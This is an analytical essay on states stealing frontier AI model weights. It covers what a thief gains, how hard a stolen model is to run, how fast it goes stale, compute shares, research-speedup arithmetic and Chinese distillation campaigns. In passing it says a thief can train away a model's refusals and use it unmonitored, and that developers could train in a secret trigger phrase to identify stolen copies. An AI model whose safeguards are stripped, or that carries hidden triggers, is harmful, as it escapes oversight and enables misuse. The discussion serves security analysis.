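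Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and left Anthropic in September, said on a podcast that he was 90% sure Chinese spies were inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the claim but no evidence for it. The claim isn't extreme by Dean's standards, since 20 compromised employees out of 2,000 would mean spies were certainly present. But a spy who can read documents may not be able to copy the weights.

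The lack of a confirmed theft is also only weak evidence that nobody has stolen anything. The victim may not notice a theft, or may notice and have good reasons to keep quiet. Suppose someone thought at the start of 2026 that there was a 20% chance of a state stealing a leading model that year. If the US notices half of such thefts and the public hears about half of those, a year without a confirmed theft should lower the estimate only to about 16%.

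States may also be waiting to steal, as China does in *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models in late 2026 were about six and a half months behind American ones on average over dozens of tests, close to the six months *AI 2027* predicted for DeepCent. Stealing a released model would therefore gain China about half a year, and stealing an unreleased one somewhat more. A government that expects much more useful models in 2027, and doubts that American companies will be much better protected by then, has good reason to save its best attempt until then.

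## What a stolen model gives the thief

A thief that copies a model's weights gets the model's abilities without paying for the computing used to train it. In the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's study of weight security, said the thief also avoids collecting the training data (more than ten terabytes for GPT-4, according to rumor) and improving the training methods. Nevo put the total cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more with talent and infrastructure included.

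The thief can also use the model in ways that a paying customer can't, because nobody monitors the thief's requests and the thief can train the model not to refuse them. RAND calls this a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse the model. In a research race, it matters more that the thief can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on the thief's own code and documents.

The copy also has the original's faults, including any hidden goals. Banerjee suggests that a developer could deliberately train its model to react to a secret phrase. If the thief sold public access to the copy, the developer could type the phrase and identify the model as its own. He doubts that selling access would be profitable, because the developer has more chips and lower costs. So a state has good reason to keep a stolen model for its own research, as China does in *AI 2027*.

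| What the developer has | Does it come with the weights? | What the thief does about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's abilities | Yes | Runs the model |
| Trained-in refusals | Yes | Trains them away if it wants to |
| The model's structure | Mostly | Works out the rest, or steals the code |
| Training methods | A few | Steals or rediscovers them |
| Software for running many copies and giving them tools | No | Steals it or writes its own |
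| Chips | No | Uses the ones it has |
| Training environments | No | Builds its own |
| The staff's judgment | Only what the model has learned | Relies on its own staff and the model |
| The next checkpoint | No | Trains its own successor, or steals again |

The entries for methods and judgment are the least certain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most of a developer's know-how is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, though they note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that a thief could get many methods by prompting the model, because those methods probably aren't in current models' training data.

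The reader is probably right about a model trained mainly on public text, but a model that has spent months working inside an AI company, with regular updates to its weights, could know far more. Even so, Agent-2 chooses experiments only as well as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, so stealing it gives China a research staff with worse judgment than most of OpenBrain's scientists.

### From the file to a working model

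Suppose the thief has only the weights of an unreleased model, with no code and no description of how it works. Someone asked on the forum LessWrong, in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, whether thieves in this position would end up with an inferior "bizarro model."

One person said the file itself would reveal quite a lot. It would list the blocks of numbers that make up the model, with their sizes and probably with informative names. Some details would be missing, such as the simple mathematical function that the model applies between layers, but if the developer had used a standard function throughout, the thief could try each standard one in turn. The same person thought a model might still work with the wrong function. The thief might then not notice the error, because an unreleased model has no public version to compare the copy with.

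A second person was much less sure. They guessed that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the developer had put into the design, and that most of that time would be spent reinventing algorithms. They pointed out that getting Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code.

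Ten engineers can do 30 person-months of work in three months, but a million person-years would take 10,000 engineers a century. So the guess covers everything from a short delay to a useless theft. The low end is more plausible for a model with a familiar design. The high end requires a lot of unpublished invention, which is more likely during a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain changes how its models reason in March 2027, a month after the theft, so Agent-3 would presumably be harder to reconstruct than Agent-2.

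But the second person called the case unrealistic, because the thieves would probably take important parts of the code too. Another participant agreed and thought it wouldn't be too hard to work out the architecture with some of the code. The person who asked the question concluded that "stealing the weights" is shorthand for stealing the weights and whatever else the thief needs to run them. That fits the takeoff forecasts, in which secrets are usually easier to steal than weights.

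A thief that knows the architecture still has to make the model run on its own chips. Developers tune their software to particular hardware, and code written for Nvidia's chips doesn't run on Huawei's without changes. A country with both kinds could start by running the model on the Nvidia chips while its engineers adapted the code for Huawei's.

Running many copies is harder than running one. The weights alone of a two-terabyte model fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The software has to split the model across these chips and keep them all busy by handling many requests at once. If the thief's software gets half as much work out of each chip as the developer's does, the thief has in effect lost half its chips.

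On its own, the model only produces text. To use it for research, the thief also needs software that lets the model run programs, read files, launch experiments and keep track of a task that lasts for days. Chinese companies already build such software for their own models, so this should be one of the easier steps. The stolen model may do worse with the thief's tools at first, since its developer trained it on different ones.

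The last step is further training. Light fine-tuning is fairly easy, but making the model much more capable takes good training environments, and the thief has to build its own.

Nevo calls the missing architecture and expertise "fairly small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights. He's right about the money, but in a takeoff the thief is also short of time. In Dean's scenario, DeepCent's progress multiplier rises from 1.5 before the theft to 4 in April, so he must expect China to replace most of what's missing within about two months. That is far less time than it takes to build an AI industry, but it is as long as DeepCent's entire lag behind the leader in August.

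### A better tool or a new workforce

How much the thief gains depends on what the model can do. If the model speeds up research by 50%, a thief that uses it for six months makes nine months' worth of algorithmic progress. The thief doesn't need enormous numbers of chips for this, because its own engineers are still doing the research and each can supervise only a limited number of copies.

Once a model can do most of the research itself, the thief no longer needs an engineer for every few copies. Its inference compute then limits how many copies it can put to work, so it may have a much smaller AI workforce than the leader even with the same model.

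Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* why that workforce could be very large. Training a model takes so many chips that the same chips can then run a huge number of copies of it. Ord cites Dario Amodei's estimate of "millions". A thief that never had the chips to train such a model also lacks the chips to run it on that scale.

Ord adds that fewer copies can run if each one needs more compute. Developers can improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each task, but if each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers do. A country with plenty of engineers and few chips would gain little at first from stealing such a system.

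Suppose a leader and a thief run the same model, but the thief has half as much compute for inference, so it runs 100,000 copies and the leader runs 200,000. The thief would probably make progress at more than half the leader's speed, because extra researchers usually add less than the ones before them. They duplicate each other's work, and the best ideas are pursued first. One way to model this is to make research speed proportional to the number of copies raised to some power below 1.

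| Exponent | Thief's speed with half the copies | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% of the leader's | 50% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 19% |

The exponents are only illustrations. With an exponent of 0.5, a thief running half as many copies as the leader would move at about 7 times normal speed while the leader moved at 10, so the thief would be less than a third slower.

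The thief could also run as many copies as the leader and give each one half as much inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 10^0.7, or roughly 5. Halving the inference compute is then like having pretrained the model with 62% of the compute. The thief would have as many AI researchers as the leader, but each would be slightly worse.

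Both versions of the example assume that a shortage of compute limits only how many copies the thief can run, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If research speed depends equally on copies and experiments, with an exponent of 0.5 for each, cutting both in half cuts the speed in half, and diminishing returns no longer help the thief.

The thief has some choice about where to accept the shortage of compute. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. A thief with the same model and half the total compute could match both amounts by using 12% and 50% of its own. It would then have 38% left for training and everything else, while OpenBrain has 69% of a total twice as large, or nearly four times as much. So the thief might match the leader's pace of research for a while, but it would have much less compute to train its next model.

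### How quickly a stolen checkpoint goes out of date

The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took first place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, at 98 days.

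A model that loses first place after seven weeks hasn't fallen far behind. According to Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or less than two points in seven weeks. The scores aren't precise enough to reliably show a difference that small. Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June, scored 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount.

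A stolen model's value to the thief depends more on how soon the thief could have had an equally good model anyway than on how long the stolen one stays the best in the world. Suppose China had stolen GPT-5.2 Pro on the day OpenAI released it, 11 December 2025. In Epoch's September data, another American model passed it eight weeks later, but no Chinese model did until Moonshot's Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. The stolen copy would have been better than any model China had built for about seven months after the theft, or for five months of use if the thief had needed two months to get it running.

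The average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 has also been seven months, according to Epoch AI, though it has ranged from four months to 14. China would have gained more from a theft before release, because the useful period would have started earlier.

A stolen model is useful for less time if the thief could make do with a published one. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. (These figures don't match well, since the top score rises 14 points a year and so takes nearly seven months to rise by 8.) In a review of 2025, Epoch AI also found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If those trends hold, a thief has about a year before anyone with a good gaming computer can run something comparable.

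These figures all come from a period when research moved at roughly its normal speed. If both countries moved five times as fast, China's seven-month lag would shrink to about six weeks, and a thief that needed two months to get the stolen model running would by then have built one as good itself. If only the leader accelerated, the stolen model would soon be outdated in America but would still be the best in China for seven months.

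Rodriguez asked Nevo about this, and Nevo agreed that a stolen model loses value as better ones arrive, at least in a contest between countries. Even there, he thought a theft might put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That estimate looks too high for Chinese companies in 2026, though a country with a weaker AI industry could gain that much. Nevo was more worried about misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

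### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

The value of a theft also depends on whether the model's most useful abilities came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

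Reinforcement learning has become more important. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year among the best models without reasoning. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress roughly coincides with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's models offer a more direct comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scored 6.6 points higher, which is more than a year's progress at the older rate. R1 still needed V3 as its base, so the comparison doesn't show that pretraining has stopped mattering.

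If most of the value is in pretraining, the thief gets a model it would struggle to train with its own chips, and it can add its own reinforcement learning afterward. The copy should also become outdated fairly slowly. Limits on data leaving the developer's datacenters work best for a very large model.

If most of a model's value comes from reinforcement learning, a thief may not need to steal the whole model. It could already have a decent pretrained model and want only what the later training added, which may fit in a much smaller file. Limits on how much data can leave the developer's servers would then offer less protection. Once the thief had a working copy, it could also train a smaller model on the copy's outputs and run that on whatever chips it had. But it wouldn't have the training environments that produced the model's abilities, and the developer would keep using them to train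 better versions, so the stolen copy would go out of date sooner than if most of its value came from pretraining.

Ord also considers a case in which developers stop making their trained models much larger and get most of their progress from longer thinking at the time of use. In his example, training compute stays at GPT-4's level while the compute used for each task rises a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a model like GPT-4, and that cost falls about fourfold each year as chips and algorithms improve. A saving of $78 million would be worth about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. The thief would still have to pay for the longer thinking, which would cost far more than the avoided training if the thief served the model as widely as the leading companies do.

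A model's need for extra thinking is a good reason to worry less about weights only if that thinking happens while people are using the model. Developers can also use it in training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its developers had two copies play 25,000 games against each other, using a slow search that looked many moves ahead, and then trained the next version to pick similar moves without the search. Repeating this put the results of a lot of computation into the weights, which a thief could have copied. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 in much the same way, so a thief who stole it would benefit from all that thinking without having to repeat the computation.

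## Whether the thief can keep pace afterward

Once the stolen model is working, the thief and the leader have roughly the same model, and both use it to build a better one. The thief usually has fewer chips, so it tends to move more slowly. How far it falls behind depends on the two speeds, and a very simple mathematical model gives a rough estimate.

### Two speeds from a level start

Suppose the leader and the thief start with equal capability, and their progress multipliers stay constant at M and m respectively. After t months, the leader has made Mt months of ordinary algorithmic progress and the thief has made mt, so the capability gap is (M − m)t. The leader reached the thief's current level after mt/M months, so the calendar lag is t − mt/M, or (1 − m/M)t.

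The lag depends only on the ratio of the two multipliers, while the gap also depends on their size. With multipliers of 25 and 10, the lag grows by 0.6 months every month and the gap grows by 15 months. With 250 and 100, the lag would grow at the same rate, but the gap would grow ten times as fast.

The table applies this to the multipliers in Dean's security forecast. Each row starts with the thief and the leader level and holds that month's speeds constant. The last column gives the time until the thief is six months behind, as DeepCent was before the theft.

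| Speeds as of | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Growth in lag per month | Growth in gap per month | Time until six months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dec 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 months | 0.5 months | 24 months |
| Apr 2027 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 months | 1 month | 30 months |
| Aug 2027 | 25 | 10 | 0.6 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Dec 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.8 months | 800 months | 7.5 months |

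At April's speeds, China would take two and a half years after a single theft to fall as far behind as it was before. At August's speeds it would take ten months, which is still about the time between the theft and superintelligence in *AI 2027*.

The model overstates the thief's position because it represents each side's progress with a single number. A thief that has copied only the weights can run an AI system as capable as the leader's but still doesn't know how to train one that good.

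### From April to August 2027

In the scenario, the multipliers change over time. If they grow exponentially between Dean's dates, OpenBrain makes about 50 months of ordinary progress from April to August, and DeepCent makes about 26. If DeepCent were level with OpenBrain in April, it would be 24 months of progress behind in August. OpenBrain makes that much progress in the last 1.2 months of the period, so DeepCent's calendar lag would be 1.2 months.

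*AI 2027* puts the lag at two months, possibly because DeepCent was already behind in April. If it spent February and March getting Agent-2 to run and made no other progress in that time, it would have been two months behind in April and about 1.8 months behind in August.

Alternatively, the two multipliers may have different baselines, since each compares a company's pace with its own pace without AI. DeepCent has fewer chips for experiments, so its researchers would probably be slower than OpenBrain's even if neither company had AI. If their unaided pace were 70% of OpenBrain's, DeepCent's multiplier of 10 would equal 7 on OpenBrain's scale. Starting level in April, DeepCent would then be 1.75 months behind in August. Either explanation is enough to make the two-month figure reasonably consistent with Dean's multipliers.

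The same arithmetic shows that, despite the theft, China's capability gap at least triples between December 2026 and August 2027, even though its lag in time shrinks from six months to two. In December, the leader's multiplier has been rising toward 2, so the six-month lag amounts to about 11 months of progress. By August, OpenBrain has been moving much faster, so the two-month lag amounts to about 34 months of progress if its multiplier grew steadily, or 50 if it was 25 for the whole two months.

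The theft didn't cause the wider gap. For a rough comparison, suppose DeepCent had failed to steal Agent-2 and its multiplier had stayed at 1.5 after December 2026.

| | Calendar lag | Capability gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026, before the theft | 6 months | 11 months |
| August 2027, after the theft | 2 months | 34 months |
| August 2027, with no theft | 7.4 months | 62 months |

So the theft cuts China's lag by more than five months and closes a bit under half of the gap it would otherwise have faced. Holding DeepCent at 1.5 probably exaggerates the effect, because its own models would have improved somewhat by August.

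These figures are calculated from a forecast and cover only algorithms. If chips account for half of AI progress and each side's chips improve at the normal rate, the gap still more than doubles, from about 8 months of total progress before the theft to 18 afterward.

### Why the lag can hold steady

When speeds vary, the lag in months changes each month by 1 minus the ratio of the thief's current speed to the leader's speed when the leader was at the same point.

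In August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. DeepCent is therefore progressing as fast as OpenBrain did at the same stage, so the lag stays at two months. That fits the story in September and October, when China is still two months behind even though OpenBrain's multiplier has risen to about 50.

It also casts some doubt on *AI 2027*'s explanation for DeepCent's slower pace, which is mainly a shortage of compute. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's chips but gets the same multiplier from a model of about the same quality, so the difference between 10 and 25 could come entirely from its older models. If the chip shortage were slowing DeepCent down, its multiplier should be below 10. Stolen secrets and the pooling of China's researchers might be making up for the missing chips, or the different baselines might be hiding the shortage's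 effect.

A thief held back only by older models can stay two months behind indefinitely, but one that is also short of chips will fall further behind at every stage. If DeepCent managed a speed of only 7 at a stage where OpenBrain had managed 10, its lag would grow by 0.3 months every month.

Carrying Dean's figures through to December 2027 gives a lag of 1.6 months and a gap of about 70 years. Dean's multipliers apparently already include the effects of sabotage, so the lag shrinks even though the United States is attacking DeepCent's systems. But these figures require OpenBrain to make about 88 years of algorithmic progress in four months, and it isn't clear that so much progress remains to be made.

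### If the leader runs out of things to discover

A hard ceiling on algorithms would let the thief catch up. Suppose that in April 2027 ten years of ordinary progress remained, the upper end of the range *AI 2027* uses to illustrate diminishing returns. With Dean's multipliers, OpenBrain would reach the ceiling about six weeks after the August figures, and DeepCent about six weeks later. The capability gap in algorithms would then be zero, however large it had been in the summer.

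Diminishing returns without a ceiling shrink the gap in progress but not the thief's lag in time. Suppose each further year of progress takes twice as much research as the year before, and the multipliers stay at 25 and 10. After six months the gap is about 13 months of progress at the original pace, instead of 90, and it can never exceed 16. But the lag is 3.6 months, the same as without diminishing returns, and it keeps growing, because both sides have to do the same research to reach a given point and the thief still does it at two-fifths of the leader's speed. The smaller gap could somewhat reassure a government worried about the balance of power on a particular day, but it wouldn't help one waiting to reach a particular capability.

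The leader's progress could also stall temporarily. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to speed up some parts of AI research much more than others, producing "growth spurts." Their example is the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code is at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. A spurt based on such improvements stalls until AI also speeds up the harder parts of the work.

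The timing of the leader's stall could matter as much to a thief as the leader's top speed. If the leader advanced at top speed for two months and then stalled for four, a thief advancing at two-fifths of that speed would catch up three months into the stall, provided it didn't stall before then.

### If experiments are the bottleneck

A shortage of compute for experiments favors the leader. In the extreme case, research speed is proportional to compute, and a better model doesn't change the ratio between the two companies' speeds. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and DeepCent has 10%, so DeepCent would move at half of OpenBrain's speed and its lag would grow by half a month every month. If the White House carried out its contingency plan and raised OpenBrain's share to 50%, DeepCent would move at a fifth of OpenBrain's speed and fall another 0.8 months behind every month.

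Real research presumably falls between this and a world in which only model quality matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, but that split doesn't show how much running fewer experiments would slow research. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well extra researchers can substitute for experimental compute.

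As an inexpensive way to find out more, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer about researchers would be especially useful for judging the effect of a theft, because stealing an AI that can do research gives a country a much larger research staff but no more chips.

Having fewer chips may also limit how much the thief gains from good algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at large scales (2.5 times a year) than at small ones (1.5 times). Some methods help only in very large training runs. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms stop helping once training compute becomes the limit, and capability is then proportional to the square of that compute. A thief with half the leader's training compute would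 then reach at most a quarter of the leader's capability, even if it knew all of the leader's methods.

### If the thief can come back

Repeated theft limits how far the thief can fall behind. If the leader progresses at 25 times the normal rate, the thief progresses at 10 times, and a theft succeeds every three months, the thief's lag grows to 1.8 months before each theft resets it to zero. The gap never exceeds 45 months of progress at the normal rate. If the thief needs a month to get each new copy running, its lag varies between 1 and 2.8 months.

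To stay within 1.8 months of the leader for four and a half months after a single theft, a thief would have to progress 50% faster than DeepCent does in August. A leader might still prefer to put its effort into preventing the next theft rather than widening its lead in chips, because each theft resets the thief's lag, and more chips only make the lag grow faster between thefts.

### Why the largest compute holders stay ahead

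Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a more general reason to expect a thief to fall behind again. They start from the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a well-known test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021, because chips had become cheaper for the same performance and algorithms needed less computation for the same result.

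Such improvements have two effects. More developers can afford to train a model of a given quality, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer can also train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A small developer can eventually train a model as good as the leader's old one, but by then the leader, which spends the most, has used the same improvements to build a better model and stay ahead.

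In the basic version of their model, each developer's spending is constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. A theft breaks the last assumption for a single AI model. The thief gets a model it couldn't have afforded to train, but it has to train the next one with its own chips, so it drifts back toward the position those chips can support. A steady supply of stolen methods helps the thief more in the long run, because it lets the thief benefit equally, as the basic version assumes, from improvements the leader had been keeping secret.

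In practice, the other two assumptions probably fail in ways that help the leader. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than everyone else and can afford the talented researchers who make proprietary advances.

The leader's advantage shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements gained the leaders little. Smaller developers can catch up in such a field, though a leader with more chips can still run more copies of an equally good model. The leader would keep that advantage even if both sides reached the ceiling on algorithms described above.

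In other fields, a small advantage is enough to win. A slightly faster trading program can take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep winning wherever one side gains only by beating the other. This is true of parts of a military contest, where a thief that was 95% as good as the leader at finding and repairing software flaws might still lose most exchanges.

Pilz and colleagues don't estimate the size of these effects, and their curves are only illustrative. Their work gives good reason to expect a thief with fewer chips to fall behind again, but whether that takes two months or two years depends on how much compute each side has and how much AI speeds up research.

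### How much compute China has

*AI 2027* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12% in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027, with American companies at 70%. Those figures look accurate so far. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates updated in November 2026, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

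China's share of compute is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share has been falling. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world total is about 20 million, since Google has about 5 million and that is roughly a quarter of it. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share from 5% to about 8%, and the full range is roughly 6.5% to 13%.

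Leaving out rented chips makes sense when the question is theft, because a state would be reckless to run a stolen American model in a foreign datacenter that an American company owned or the US government could shut down. Rented chips could still help indirectly by taking over ordinary work and freeing up chips in China.

These estimates are also a better guide to chips' rated speed than to research. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the usual conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance, especially for Huawei's chips. Measured by rated speed, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China by April 2026.

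Huawei overtook Nvidia partly because tighter American controls had interrupted Nvidia's official exports. So far, the controls also seem to be limiting China's total AI compute, because Huawei can't replace what Nvidia would have sold. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

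Some chips still get past the export controls, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In April 2026, Nvidia was also preparing to sell China the H200, a more advanced chip than the H20 it had been selling before the pause. China's share could rise again if those sales are large.

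The AI Futures Project argues in a blog post, *Why America Wins*, that the US would keep its lead in compute even if it continues to enforce its chip controls poorly, China quickly pools nearly all its compute, and American companies barely pool theirs. It also expects Chinese chip production to grow too slowly to matter by 2027.

The assumption about pooling compute matters most for a theft, because the thief's national project competes with one company. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and much of the world's supply isn't used by the top AI developers. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share of the world's compute grows by about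 a third each year.

Suppose the leading developer had 10% of the world's compute when China stole its model, and China had pooled most of its own 8 to 10%. The two projects would have nearly the same number of chips, and China might keep up as long as its methods were good enough. If the leader instead had 30% of the world's compute, with the national totals unchanged, it would have three or four times as many chips as China's project. If research speed were proportional to chips, China would then fall about 0.7 months further behind every month.

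### How strong the research loop is

The multipliers are less certain than the compute shares. Dean has OpenBrain's multiplier rise from 2 to 1,000 in a year, which requires AI to speed up AI research enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether this could continue without any growth in staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

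Their basic loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, then to more effective research, and back to better algorithms. They describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which they put at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
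- The response of AI capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 when they use the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of capability.
- The response of research effort to more capable AI, which nobody has measured well.

With the first two numbers fixed, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on Epoch's index has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

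One estimate is that the uplift from using AI has actually grown by about 9% for each point that models' scores have risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Early coding tools gave little clear benefit, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Growth of 15% a point would have required roughly a ninefold increase.

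Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure was two, research became only about 4% more productive with each point. On this evidence, a leader that stopped adding staff and chips would gradually slow down, even with help from AI.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

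Other researchers disagree, some expecting faster progress and some slower. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) account for AI raising economic output, which then pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts progress closer to linear, because adding more AI agents and compute also adds friction and repeated work.

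The economic part of the loop mostly helps the leader. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A government can pay for chips without AI revenue, but export controls limit how many it can buy. A government that keeps the stolen model secret also can't sell access to it.

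If the loop is weak, a thief can stay fairly close for a long time. If the multipliers stayed at 2 for the leader and 1.5 for the thief, a thief that started level would be six months behind after two years, and the capability gap would be only 12 months of progress at the normal, unaccelerated rate. The stolen model would also give the thief much less of an advantage, since a model that only doubles the pace of research falls far short of an automated research staff.

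If a strong loop takes six years to run its course, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, China has time to build chip factories, as it does in the slower branch of romeo's *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. A thief could then fall behind for several years and still win.

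## What rivals gain without stealing weights

Without stealing weights, Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, acquire American methods, or do their own research with the help of published models. The sooner they could get an equally good model in these ways, the less they would gain from stealing one.

### Distillation

A company that distills a model sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The answers are more useful if they include the steps the original model took to solve each problem. The original model can also grade the work of the company's model, which helps with reinforcement learning.

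In June 2026 Anthropic described one such campaign in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The alleged campaign concentrated on software engineering, long tasks and the reasoning a model needs to act on its own. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating a little over half as many exchanges in total.

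That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but far less data than pretraining uses. If the average exchange was 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba collected about 29 billion tokens. GPT-4's training data was rumored to be ten terabytes, or about 2.5 trillion tokens, so the campaign would have produced roughly 1% as much. Alibaba therefore still needed a good pretrained model of its own, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets the pretraining too.

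The most detailed official account is a joint warning by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it has made development significantly faster, but they don't say by how many months.

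Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released R1 and V3 by early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more plausible, but the dates leave little time for distillation. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled the model for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator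 Gillibrand, 2026). Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless it had early access, it had less than three weeks to query Fable 5, so the answers can have shaped only the last part of K3's training.

China's Commerce Ministry made a similar point in a statement about K3, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that Chinese companies release their models too soon after American ones for the accusation of distillation to be fair, that there was no evidence of it, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The short interval is a reasonable argument that Moonshot didn't rely heavily on the latest American model, but the company had plenty of time to learn from earlier ones.

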